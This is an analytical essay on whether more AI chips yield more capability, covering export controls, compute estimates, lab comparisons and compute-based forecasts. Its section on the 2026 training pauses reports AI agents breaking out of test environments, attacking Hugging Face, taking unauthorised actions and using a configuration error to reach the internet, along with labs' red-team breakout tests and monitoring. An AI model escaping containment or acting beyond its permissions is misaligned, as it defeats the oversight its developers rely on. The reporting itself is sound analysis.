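Outsiders cannot assign chips to laboratories at random, but some events since 2022 have separated chips from capability well enough to test whether more chips produce more AI. The United States has kept its best chips from China. OpenAI has replaced a model with a better one that probably took less compute to train. Companies with very large stocks of chips have released weaker models than companies that were short of them. In 2026, two laboratories stopped some of their training even though the chips were ready to use.

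Most of the comparisons rely on estimates of training compute and ECI scores published by Epoch AI.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 139 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 |
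| V3 (updated) | DeepSeek | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 137 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 150 |

Epoch AI calls its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. The scores come from two editions of its data, which can differ by about two points for the same model. Each score is also uncertain by several points.

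### DeepSeek and the export controls

The United States has about five times as much AI supercomputing capacity as China. If compute determined capability, the best American model should beat the best Chinese one, and developers with far larger training runs should beat those with small ones.

American models have led the index continuously since 2023, but training compute predicted the scores of individual models poorly. Grok 3 came out a month after R1 and used nearly 90 times as much training compute. At the slopes estimated earlier, between 3.5 and 6.5 points per log unit of compute, Grok 3 should have scored 16 to 29 points higher than R1, but the two scored about the same. R1's reasoning training explains only a little of this, because the updated V3, which is not a reasoning model, came within about two points of Grok 3.

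Epoch AI replies that V3 is an example of ordinary algorithmic progress. The original V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4. If efficiency triples each year, a developer could by then match GPT-4 with a seventh of the compute, and DeepSeek used about a sixth. But the updated V3 scored about 11 points above GPT-4, which weakens this reply. Ordinary progress also doesn't fully explain how DeepSeek matched Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of its compute. Meta released Llama only five months before V3, and efficiency should have improved by a factor of about 1.6 in that time, so either DeepSeek was ahead of the trend or Meta was behind it.

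Laboratories with more chips can adopt efficient methods developed by those with fewer. Epoch AI expects the main innovations in DeepSeek's V3, such as its new attention design, to keep working at much larger scale, so a laboratory with more chips could use them to train a better model than DeepSeek could. DeepSeek had less hardware than its rivals, but IAPS attributes part of V3's low training cost to better Nvidia chips.

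DeepSeek's V4 Pro fits the trend more closely. It matched GPT-5's score eight and a half months later with about a seventh of the compute. Efficiency would roughly double over that period at the older estimate of threefold growth a year, and grow about fivefold at the tenfold annual rate that Anson Ho now favours. At the higher rate, DeepSeek would have needed few special techniques to match GPT-5 with that much less compute.

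### How far Chinese models trail

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones on the ECI by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. That is close to the gap that would result if capability rose with the logarithm of compute. At a slope of 6.5 points, a developer with a fifth of the compute would score 10.5 points lower, which is nearly nine months of progress at the frontier. At a slope of 3.5 points, it would be about five months behind. The match may be partly luck, because a country's share of capacity does not measure the size of its largest training run, and China lacks other things besides chips.

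Estimates of how far Chinese models trailed American ones in 2026 vary. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and many people thought China had caught up. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated a provisional ECI score for K3. The score fell between those of two American models, one released in February and one released in March, so K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The same method gives a gap of only about a month and a half with an index from the firm Artificial Analysis.

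The choice of tests explains much of that difference. Moonshot reported results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, and that none seriously tested mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older.

The gap between Chinese and American models looks smallest in percentage scores. Bloomberg Intelligence found that the best Chinese model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, against 83.4 for Anthropic's, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. The gap had been 15 per cent earlier in the year. Caixin Global (2026) reports a similar gap of 2.7 per cent from Stanford's annual AI Index. But test scores flatten near the top, so models of quite different ability can get similar scores.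 On the Artificial Analysis index, which recently added harder tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

A model's rank also depends on when it is measured. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July, but by mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). K3 fell because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had released new models.

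Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so the lag of open models is a related measure. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 ECI points. The frontier normally takes about seven months to gain 8 points, but closed models improved unusually fast in this period, gaining about that much in the five months between Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. The gap in capability was therefore larger than is usual for a four-month lag.

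scaling01 estimates that Moonshot or Z.ai will match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about eight and a half to nine months after its announcement in April 2026. That would be longer than K3's lag because Anthropic has been gaining about 25 points a year, compared with 14 for Moonshot and 16 for Z.ai. These estimates are extrapolated from a few models per company, but they do not suggest that the gap is about to close.

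### Why the gap is not wider

Chinese models may owe some of their capability to compute that belongs to American companies. In distillation, one model learns from another's output, and developers can also use a stronger model to grade a weaker one's answers. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies, including the FBI and the NSA, said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models. According to Tom's Hardware, several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on the practice. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much it has helped.

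If distillation helped a lot, the claim that more chips produce more AI still holds for the world as a whole, because somebody had to buy the chips that trained the original model. It does not hold for a single country or company, because an American laboratory's chips would be producing some of China's AI, and the laboratory's rivals would get part of the benefit without paying for it.

Catching up also takes less compute than leading, even without copying any output. In the earlier example, a research team tested 100 ideas and used 41 per cent as much compute on tests as on its final training run. A follower that knew which method had won could test only that one at large scale, using 10 per cent as much compute as the final run. As Z.ai's disclosures showed, the spending of Chinese companies gives mixed support for this idea. If followers do need less compute, that would help to explain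 why Chinese models follow closely and never lead.

Chinese developers have also had more chips than the export rules suggest. Smugglers brought in a large number, and data centres elsewhere in Asia have rented capacity to Chinese customers. The controls have reduced China's access to chips without ending it, so they are a weaker test of what a developer can do without chips.

Late in 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on foreign rental. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. If both are right, the same rule left a developer short of compute and working chips without customers. Tom's Hardware suggests that China's lag could grow to nine months as a result, though better American defences against distillation would also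 contribute.

Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, regards chips as China's main constraint. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she points out that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but cannot turn it into compute without advanced chips and memory. She also writes that the shortage leaves researchers less free to try new ideas. Chinese-made chips are a poor substitute so far. Based on the top speeds Tom's Hardware lists, matching one Nvidia Rubin would take 17 to 25 of Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT chips.

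But Qian also lists shortages besides chips. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries and have fewer suppliers of specialised training data. Some of the seven-month lag must come from these shortages, so even an exact measurement of the lag would not show the effect of chips alone. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence, by contrast, thinks Chinese researchers are getting so good at fitting models to domestic hardware that the export controls may stop working.

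Of the five premises, the one about research fits these cases least well. Chinese developers could use methods and perhaps outputs from other people's experiments, so for them research partly replaced chips. The premise that nothing else runs short before chips looks sounder in China than in the United States, where power and buildings have also become scarce.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each new generation of GPT. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern. It probably used less than GPT-4.5, the model before it. GPT-4.5 took roughly 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training compute, about ten times as much as GPT-4, and Epoch AI's estimate implies that GPT-5 used about a third as much as GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was still better at coding, search and many other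 useful tasks.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to new post-training techniques. Until recently, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to train models to reason, which made additional post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. A developer could then spend $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training to match a model that would have taken $200 million and $2 million. The estimate is based on limited data and varies by benchmark.

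OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, the compute and enough good practice problems. The necessary experiments take more compute on a larger model because the model has to attempt every problem. Competition also gave OpenAI a reason not to wait. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model, which he called "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view.

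The strong claim fails for a single model, because more training compute gives more capability only when the method stays the same, and here the method changed. The change was large, according to Epoch AI's figures. Since September 2024, the top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, while the best models without reasoning have gained only 6 points a year.

GPT-4.5 is poor evidence against scaling. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by tmychow, estimates a scaling trend from the scores of the eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. These models came out within eight months, so better methods should account for little of the difference between them. The trend, extended from GPT-4 to ten times the compute, predicted GPT-4.5's results fairly well, and GPT-4.5 may even have beaten it. Reasoning training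 still gave a larger improvement for the same money.

A company may also use more compute overall even when a new model's final training run uses less. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was projected to nearly double in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks that, with experiments included, developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5. OpenAI was acquiring many more chips at the time, although someone looking only at final training runs would have concluded that it needed fewer.

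The saving in compute was also partly a one-off, because developers could expand post-training with little extra compute only while it was a small part of the total. Qian cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute rose from about 5 per cent in early 2024 to a projected 55 per cent by late 2026, while pre-training's fell from 67 per cent to 7. If that is even roughly right, developers can no longer get large gains from a small part of their compute. Epoch AI expected this in 2025 and predicted that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-4.5.

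### xAI, Meta and Anthropic

xAI is the clearest case of a company whose large chip holdings did not put it ahead. In February 2025, a week after xAI released Grok 3, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 3 points higher with about a tenth of Grok 3's training compute, although some of its advantage came from reasoning training. That summer Grok 4, with an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, scored no higher than OpenAI's o3 had in April. A month later, GPT-5 scored higher than both with about an eighth of Grok 4's compute.

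The models of April 2026 show a similar order. The scores come from Epoch AI.

| Model, April 2026 | Developer | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 156.3 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 154.6 |
| V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 149.7 |
| Grok 4.3 Beta | xAI | 148.9 |

xAI's Grok was more than 7 points behind Anthropic's Claude, or about half a year of frontier progress, and level with a model from a Chinese company under export controls. Yet xAI had chips to spare, and a month later Anthropic, which was short of them, made a deal to rent xAI's Colossus 1 data centre.

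Meta, one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips, also had trouble turning compute into a leading model. Epoch AI reports that Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used over three times as much training compute as GPT-4 but did not clearly beat competitors' best models. Meta's later model, Muse Spark, did much better, and by September Meta and SpaceXAI both had models that ranked above Kimi K3. These recoveries suggest that neither company simply lacked the skill to use its chips, but chips alone had not been enough to put either in the lead.

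Anthropic was in nearly the opposite position to xAI in 2026. Ojha's *The Compute Crunch* describes two leaked OpenAI memos. In one, OpenAI called Anthropic's failure to secure more compute a "strategic misstep" and blamed it for Anthropic's usage limits and unreliable service. In the other, OpenAI told investors that it planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030 and expected Anthropic to have 7 or 8 by the end of 2027. The comparison makes OpenAI look better because its figure is for a date years later, and Ojha suspects that the leaks were marketing.

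Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that his company spends somewhat less on compute than some rivals because data centres take a year or two to build, so he has to order compute based on revenue he only expects. In his example, revenue growing tenfold a year would rise from $10 billion at the start of 2026 to $1 trillion at the end of 2027. If Anthropic bought enough compute for that and revenue reached only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. A company's chip stock therefore reflects how much risk its managers accepted a year or two earlier, as well as how good its researchers are.

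Buying fewer chips limited how much AI work Anthropic could handle. Ojha puts its service at about 99 per cent uptime, which means roughly seven hours of failures a month, whereas much of the internet aims for 99.99 per cent, or about four minutes. Meanwhile, its models stayed at or near the top, and Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index in late 2026. For these companies, chip supply limited how much AI work they could sell more than it limited how good their models were.

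Defenders of the claim can answer that a company may own chips without using them all to train models. Meta, for example, also uses its chips to choose posts and advertisements for billions of people. Defenders can also point to xAI, which was founded only in 2023, years after OpenAI and Anthropic, and could hardly have come within months of the frontier so quickly without buying an enormous number of chips. Since 2023, no company without access to a great deal of compute has held the lead. Anthropic's later decisions also support the claim, because after doing well with less compute, it took on the roughly $900 billion of commitments mentioned earlier, mostly for computing.

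These cases fit the weak form of the claim, that a developer needs a large amount of compute to compete. Above that level, methods, data and people seem to determine which developers lead. The cases contradict the premise that no other input runs short before compute does.

### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped using its frontier models in research clusters for work in which they could run code. It also paused some of its training for two weeks, Fortune (2026) reported in August. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs stayed on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

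Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after it found that its models had taken unauthorised actions, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

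During those weeks, another thousand chips would have added nothing to the training runs, which were paused for lack of confidence that the models could not escape. This contradicts the strong claim, which predicts no slowdown because the companies had as many chips as before.

During the September pause, OpenAI used some of its capacity to run teams of agents that tried to break out of its own research systems, and they found real routes to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes one result, a flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. The pause covered reinforcement learning and the internal use of frontier models, so the chips that served customers could keep running. There seem to be no public figures for how much capacity stood idle at either company. At $2 an hour each, 100,000 chips cost about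 $53 million over 11 days whether or not anyone uses them, so both companies had good reason to find other work for them.

The pauses were also too short to visibly affect capability. At 14 ECI points a year, losing all progress during OpenAI's two weeks and 11 days would amount to about one point, which is less than the uncertainty in any one model's score. A defender can fairly say that a choice to wait 11 days is weak evidence about what limits AI over several years.

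The new safeguards may matter more than the pauses did, because they last. OpenAI's monitoring will take roughly 20 per cent of the computing power used to run the models it watches, according to SmarterX, an AI education company. A laboratory running its models on 100 chips would then need another 20 for the monitors. With safety work of this kind, a laboratory needs more chips to produce the same useful output.

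Sam Altman wrote in a post about the earlier, two-week pause in reinforcement learning that he expected "confidence in safety to increasingly set the pace of AI progress." Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI was also rewriting the main document that sets its safety rules and adding safeguards earlier in development. If Altman is right, pauses could become longer or more frequent, and the number of chips a laboratory owns would be a worse predictor of how fast its models improve.

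### Exceptions and averages

The strong form of the claim is that the amount of compute determines the amount of AI, so a few clear exceptions are enough to refute it for capability. Grok 3 and R1 are hard to dismiss, because a 90-fold difference is far larger than any plausible error in the estimates. The cases are weaker evidence against the claim about volume, because Anthropic's limits on its customers and Z.ai's reported delays both look like effects of a chip shortage.

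These exceptions cannot show how much compute helps on average, because they are not a random sample. DeepSeek became famous because it did so well with so few chips, while the many developers with few chips and mediocre models get no headlines. Even where compute matters a great deal, a model with more of it often performs worse than a model with less. In the regression on 809 language models described earlier, compute explained 32 per cent of the variation in performance. With a link of that strength and a roughly bell-shaped spread of results, the model with more compute would be the worse one in about three of every ten random pairs.

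The curbs on renting chips abroad may eventually provide a better test. They should hurt developers who rent Nvidia chips more than those who have moved to Huawei's, as DeepSeek is trying to do. If the renters fall further behind over the next year, lack of chips is the likely reason, because tighter American defences against distillation should affect both groups.

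## Forecasts of AI built on the growth of chips

Since 2020, several well-known forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability have started from the growth of computing power. If forecasters can predict how much compute that level requires and when developers will have it, they can work out a date. Some of these forecasts are now old enough to check.

### How a compute-based forecast works

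The forecaster projects how fast spending on training will grow, how fast the computation per dollar will grow, and how fast algorithmic efficiency will grow. Multiplying the three rates gives G, the yearly growth in effective compute. If the largest training runs now have effective compute T₀ and some ability needs T₁, then:

years to wait = ln(T₁/T₀) / ln(G)

Suppose that each year spending doubles, computation per dollar grows 1.4 times and efficiency triples. Effective compute then grows 8.4 times a year (G = 8.4), and an ability that needs a million times today's effective compute is about 6.5 years away. If the ability needs ten times more, the wait grows by only 13 months. But if efficiency grows only 1.3 times a year, the wait rises from 6.5 years to almost 11. An error in a growth rate compounds every year, so it can matter more than a large error in the requirement.

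Each step relies on one of the five premises.

| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Project spending and the price of computation | Purchases become working compute |
| Project algorithmic efficiency | Some view on whether research needs compute, and so whether efficiency would slow if chip growth did |
| Convert effective compute into an ability | More training compute gives more capability |
| Count how many copies of the model can work (in some forecasts) | More inference compute gives more AI work |
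| Name a date | No other input binds first |

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra circulated a draft report that tried to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. She defined this as AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much compute such a system would need, so she used the human brain as a guide and made six estimates, which she called biological anchors. Epoch AI summarises them.

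The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does between birth and age 32. The evolution anchor is all the computation nervous systems have done since the first neurons, assuming the average ancestor had about as much brainpower as a nematode worm. The genome anchor is based on a model that runs at the brain's processing speed and has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

Cotra gave 65 per cent of the weight to the other three anchors, which assume a neural network that runs at the brain's speed. They differ in how long the network must run before it is clear whether a change has made it better or worse. This takes up to about 17 minutes for the short version, up to 12 days for the medium one and up to 32 years for the long one. Cotra considered this length of time the largest source of uncertainty in her forecast. She kept back 10 per cent of the weight in case all six anchors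 were too low.

She then projected when a developer could afford that much compute. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1 per cent of the largest economy's GDP. The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years. In the model, transformative AI had an 8 per cent chance of arriving before 2030 and a 47 per cent chance of arriving before 2050. The median arrival year was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

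*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, compares Cotra's assumptions with what followed. She expected effective compute to grow about 3.6 times a year, but it grew 10.7 times a year. She was nearly right about spending and prices. Her main error was in algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to grow about 30 per cent a year, but the measured growth was 200 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, this error accounts for roughly three-quarters of the shortfall in her forecast.

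Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of her forecast she had researched least. She relied mainly on a study that found a 44-fold fall over seven years in the compute needed to match AlexNet, and then assumed slower progress for harder tasks. The retrospective argues that progress is faster on hard tasks, because the easy improvements on older tasks have already been made. This fits evidence that efficiency has grown faster for large models than for small ones.

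The dates below show how much the growth rate matters. They are calculated from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in mid-2020, using a constant growth rate. Cotra's dates are later than those in the 3.6 column, partly because she capped spending.

| Anchor | Weight | Median requirement (FLOP) | Reached at 3.6 times a year | Reached at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 2028 | 2024 |
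| Neural network, short | 15% | 10³² | 2035 | 2028 |
| Genome | 10% | 10³³ | 2037 | 2029 |
| Neural network, medium | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2040 | 2031 |
| Neural network, long | 20% | 10³⁷ | 2044 | 2033 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2052 | 2037 |

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, objected to the whole approach. He did not trust the anchors, and he expected some new method to make the calculation irrelevant. According to the retrospective, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result, and no such new method has appeared. With the measured growth rates, a later version of the model gives a date of about 2030.

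That date is still untested. The retrospective shows that Cotra's inputs can be corrected, but it can't show that any of her anchors is the right requirement. At the measured rate, developers passed the lifetime anchor in about 2024 without producing anything comparable to the Industrial Revolution, so that anchor was probably too low.

### Davidson's model of takeoff

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asks how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. His best guess, given in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, is that the second needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as the first. He interpolates between the two to estimate how much AI could do along the way.

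Cotra's model took growth rates as inputs. In Davidson's model, AI that can do part of the work of improving chips and algorithms speeds up that work, and its earnings attract more investment. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he predicts that the whole transition will take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

To cross a 10,000-fold gap in three years, effective compute has to grow about 21-fold a year. At the measured rate of 10.7-fold a year, crossing the gap would take almost four years, and at Cotra's expected rate it would take about seven. So the three-year figure depends entirely on the feedback from AI to AI research, though the forecast as a whole does not.

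That feedback is the weakest part, because a shortage of compute for experiments may hold research back. In Davidson's model, investment in hardware grows as AI becomes more useful, which eases the shortage. But factories would have to respond within a year or two, and new fabs take longer. The model also doesn't include a calculation of whether the extra investment would be profitable for companies.

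### The compute forecast behind AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research and becomes vastly better at it than people by the end of 2027. Its chip numbers come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). Unlike Cotra, Dean built his forecast up from the supply chain.

Dean expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, or about 2.25 times a year. Each year, chips would do 1.35 times as much calculation per unit of area, and factories would produce 1.65 times as much chip area. He based the second figure on capacity for advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. He expected both to double each year, but lowered the figure because each new generation is harder to make.

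The leading AI company's share of this stock would also grow by about half each year, so its compute would grow 3.4-fold each year, or about 40-fold in three years.

The chip forecast has held up well so far. Dean projected 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the sales estimates described earlier had passed 15 million by late that year. He expected the leading company to use about 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits.

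Dean was less accurate about wafers. He thought AI would use at most about 40 per cent of TSMC's advanced production by 2027, so wafers would limit growth only after that year. But the most advanced fabs were already full in the spring of 2026.

Dean also overestimated the size of training runs. He projected a run of 10²⁷ FLOP that would finish in May 2025. Grok 4, released that July, used about half as much compute, and GPT-5, released in August, used about a fifteenth. The chips arrived roughly on schedule, but OpenAI used fewer of them to train one model than he expected, so a forecast of GPT-5's capability based on his chip forecast would have assumed too much training compute.

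The scenario's fast progress in 2027 depends on more than chips. In the first quarter, AI makes research four times as fast as it would otherwise be, and by the last quarter, 2,000 times as fast. Over the same period, the leading company's experimental compute grows only about fivefold. The number of AI researchers doubles to 600,000, and each works nearly twice as fast. Most of the acceleration must therefore come from each AI researcher becoming much better at research and needing far fewer experiments to make a discovery.

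Dean treats experiments as a bottleneck. In his scenario, the company uses only 6 per cent of its compute to run AI researchers and 35 per cent for their experiments, because more researchers would mostly wait for chips. He calls this part of his work a best guess and says the chip totals are relatively independent of the scenario, so a reader can accept those totals and still reject the 2,000-fold speed-up.

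### Earlier warnings that compute growth could not last

A forecaster who extrapolates a trend has to decide when it will end. *On AI and Compute*, a forum post from 2019, took up Carey's argument about cost and concluded that OpenAI's trend could last only about two and a half more years.

The post also offered two milestones, based on a low estimate of the brain's speed. The first, about 10²⁵ FLOP, is the calculation a brain does in 18 years. The second, about 10²⁶ FLOP, is the calculation it does in 300 years, roughly the time a person would need to play as many games of Go as AlphaGo Zero did in training. The author expected a project to reach the first milestone within five years even if growth slowed. GPT-4 reached it after four, and Grok 3 passed the second in 2025. The author also expected developers to reach this much compute before they had the right algorithms, which looks reasonable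 because neither model could do everything an 18-year-old can.

Lohn and Musser (2022) gave the fullest warning in *AI and Compute*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University. They argued that training compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months, for three reasons.

The first was cost. If the trend continued, the largest training run would cost over $450 million by the end of 2021 and more than the GDP of the United States by June 2026. If the price of computation halved every two years, the cost would pass GDP only 11 months later.

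Lohn and Musser also expected chips to run short. They calculated that by December 2025 a single model would require every AI chip in every data centre for three years. If there were ten times as many chips as they estimated, that date would be only one year later.

Engineering was also a problem, because the largest models no longer fit on one chip. Megatron-Turing, a language model announced in 2021, ran on 4,480 GPUs, with each copy of the model spread over 280. Passing results between so many chips causes congestion, which Lohn and Musser considered arguably the main obstacle to larger models.

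The trend did break. It implied a training run of nearly 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2021, but Epoch AI estimates that the first model to use more than that was Grok 3, in February 2025. By then the old trend implied about 500 times as much compute as Grok 3 used.

The prediction was more accurate than the three reasons given for it. Engineers found ways to train on tens of thousands of chips at once, and no training run came close to using all the world's chips. Cost is the most convincing reason, because even the richest developers spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a final run in 2025 rather than the hundreds of billions the trend required.

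Growth then continued at about fivefold a year, which is still very fast. Lohn and Musser had expected growth to slow gradually, so this does not contradict them outright. But they also concluded that progress would depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute, and advised governments to favour researchers' skills over outspending rivals on hardware. Developers then bought chips on a scale that would have looked extravagant in 2022. Forecasters today may likewise be able to show that an exponential trend must end without knowing how much growth will follow.

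### Task length if compute slows

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) includes a slowdown in compute growth in its forecast of METR's time horizon. The time horizon is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that AI can complete half the time. It doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

Their model has two parts. Time horizon depends on effective training compute, and algorithmic efficiency grows only through experiments, which need compute too. In the long run:

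growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + r × growth of E)

- Y is the time horizon.
- C is training compute.
- E is experimental compute.
- γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 per cent and the methods stay the same.
- r is the growth in algorithmic efficiency for each percentage point of growth in experimental compute.

The growth rates are in logarithms. If C and E grow at the same rate, halving that rate halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so a doubling that took seven months would take 14.

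The result depends on γ staying constant, so Whitfill and colleagues checked it on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the methods barely change but the compute does. They estimated γ at about 0.45, which means that ten times the training compute makes the tasks models can complete 2.8 times as long. On the ECI scale, that is about 3 points per log unit, close to the low slope that Ho and colleagues found, though both estimates rely partly on the same Llama models. The fit was good, with some levelling off among the largest models.

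OpenAI's own projection of its spending on compute implies that growth slows from about 2028. On that projection, AI would first complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. The delay is seven years for AI that completes them 80 per cent of the time. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

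Two checks changed the size of the delay. When the model included human researchers, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of the time horizon by 45 per cent instead of 50. Letting γ fall as AI models grew, as it might given the levelling off, raised the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven.

The main objection is that the model assumes no AI system can make progress in AI research without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues accept this and say that their forecast holds only until such systems exist. They could exist soon. In its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected substantial automation of AI research once the time horizon reached tens of hours, and the best models were approaching a full day by early 2026. METR expected limits on compute to slow progress only somewhat, because developers would put more effort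 into algorithms.

The steady trend behind the model is also in doubt. The retrospective on Cotra's forecast notes that time horizons began to grow faster around 2024, when reasoning models arrived. If a new method can speed up progress without compute growing faster to match, progress is not strictly proportional to the growth of compute.

### What a slowdown would do to the capability index

The fitted slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index is 6.5 points per natural log unit of compute, so compute that grows 3.3-fold a year contributes about 7.8 points a year (6.5 × ln 3.3). If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, compute would contribute about 2.6 points a year.

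This leaves out algorithms, which have provided the rest of the index's total rise of about 14.5 points a year. If they kept contributing the same amount after the slowdown, the index would rise by about 9.3 points a year. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the index would rise by only 4.9 points a year.

| | Compute grows 3.3 times a year | Compute grows 1.5 times a year |
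|---|---|---|
| Points from compute | 7.8 | 2.6 |
| Total rise if algorithms are unaffected | 14.5 | 9.3 |
| Total rise if algorithms slow in proportion | 14.5 | 4.9 |

The slope matters less than whether research depends on compute. At 3.5 points per log unit, the slowdown would reduce the contribution of compute from 4.2 points to 1.4. The index would then rise by 11.7 points a year if algorithmic progress were unaffected, and again by 4.9 if algorithmic progress slowed in proportion. Whether research depends on compute is therefore the most important thing to know about a slowdown, but it is also the premise with the most contradictory evidence.

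The calculation also assumes that training compute grows at the same rate as the chip stock, but developers could delay the effect by using a larger share of their chips for training. It does not cover the volume of AI work, which would keep growing even in the slow case.

### Will growth slow after 2027?

In 2025 the case for a slowdown rested largely on construction times. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a developer can rent a few thousand chips almost at once and buy tens of thousands in about half a year. A large data centre takes one to two years, and a new leading-edge fab takes four or five. Each tenfold increase in scale therefore adds about a year to the time between the decision to invest and the finished model.

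The delay matters because investors want to see returns before they commit more money, so a thousandfold expansion has to happen in stages, each taking longer than the last. On these assumptions, a company on OpenAI's path would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute in about 2035 instead of 2030. Epoch AI acknowledges that the added delay could be much shorter. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and better forecasts of economic value might let investors commit before they see results.

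*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that funding cannot sustain the current pace of growth beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then, and that natural text will run out at around the same time. Without that success, developers would need until about 2050 to repeat this decade's growth in pre-training compute.

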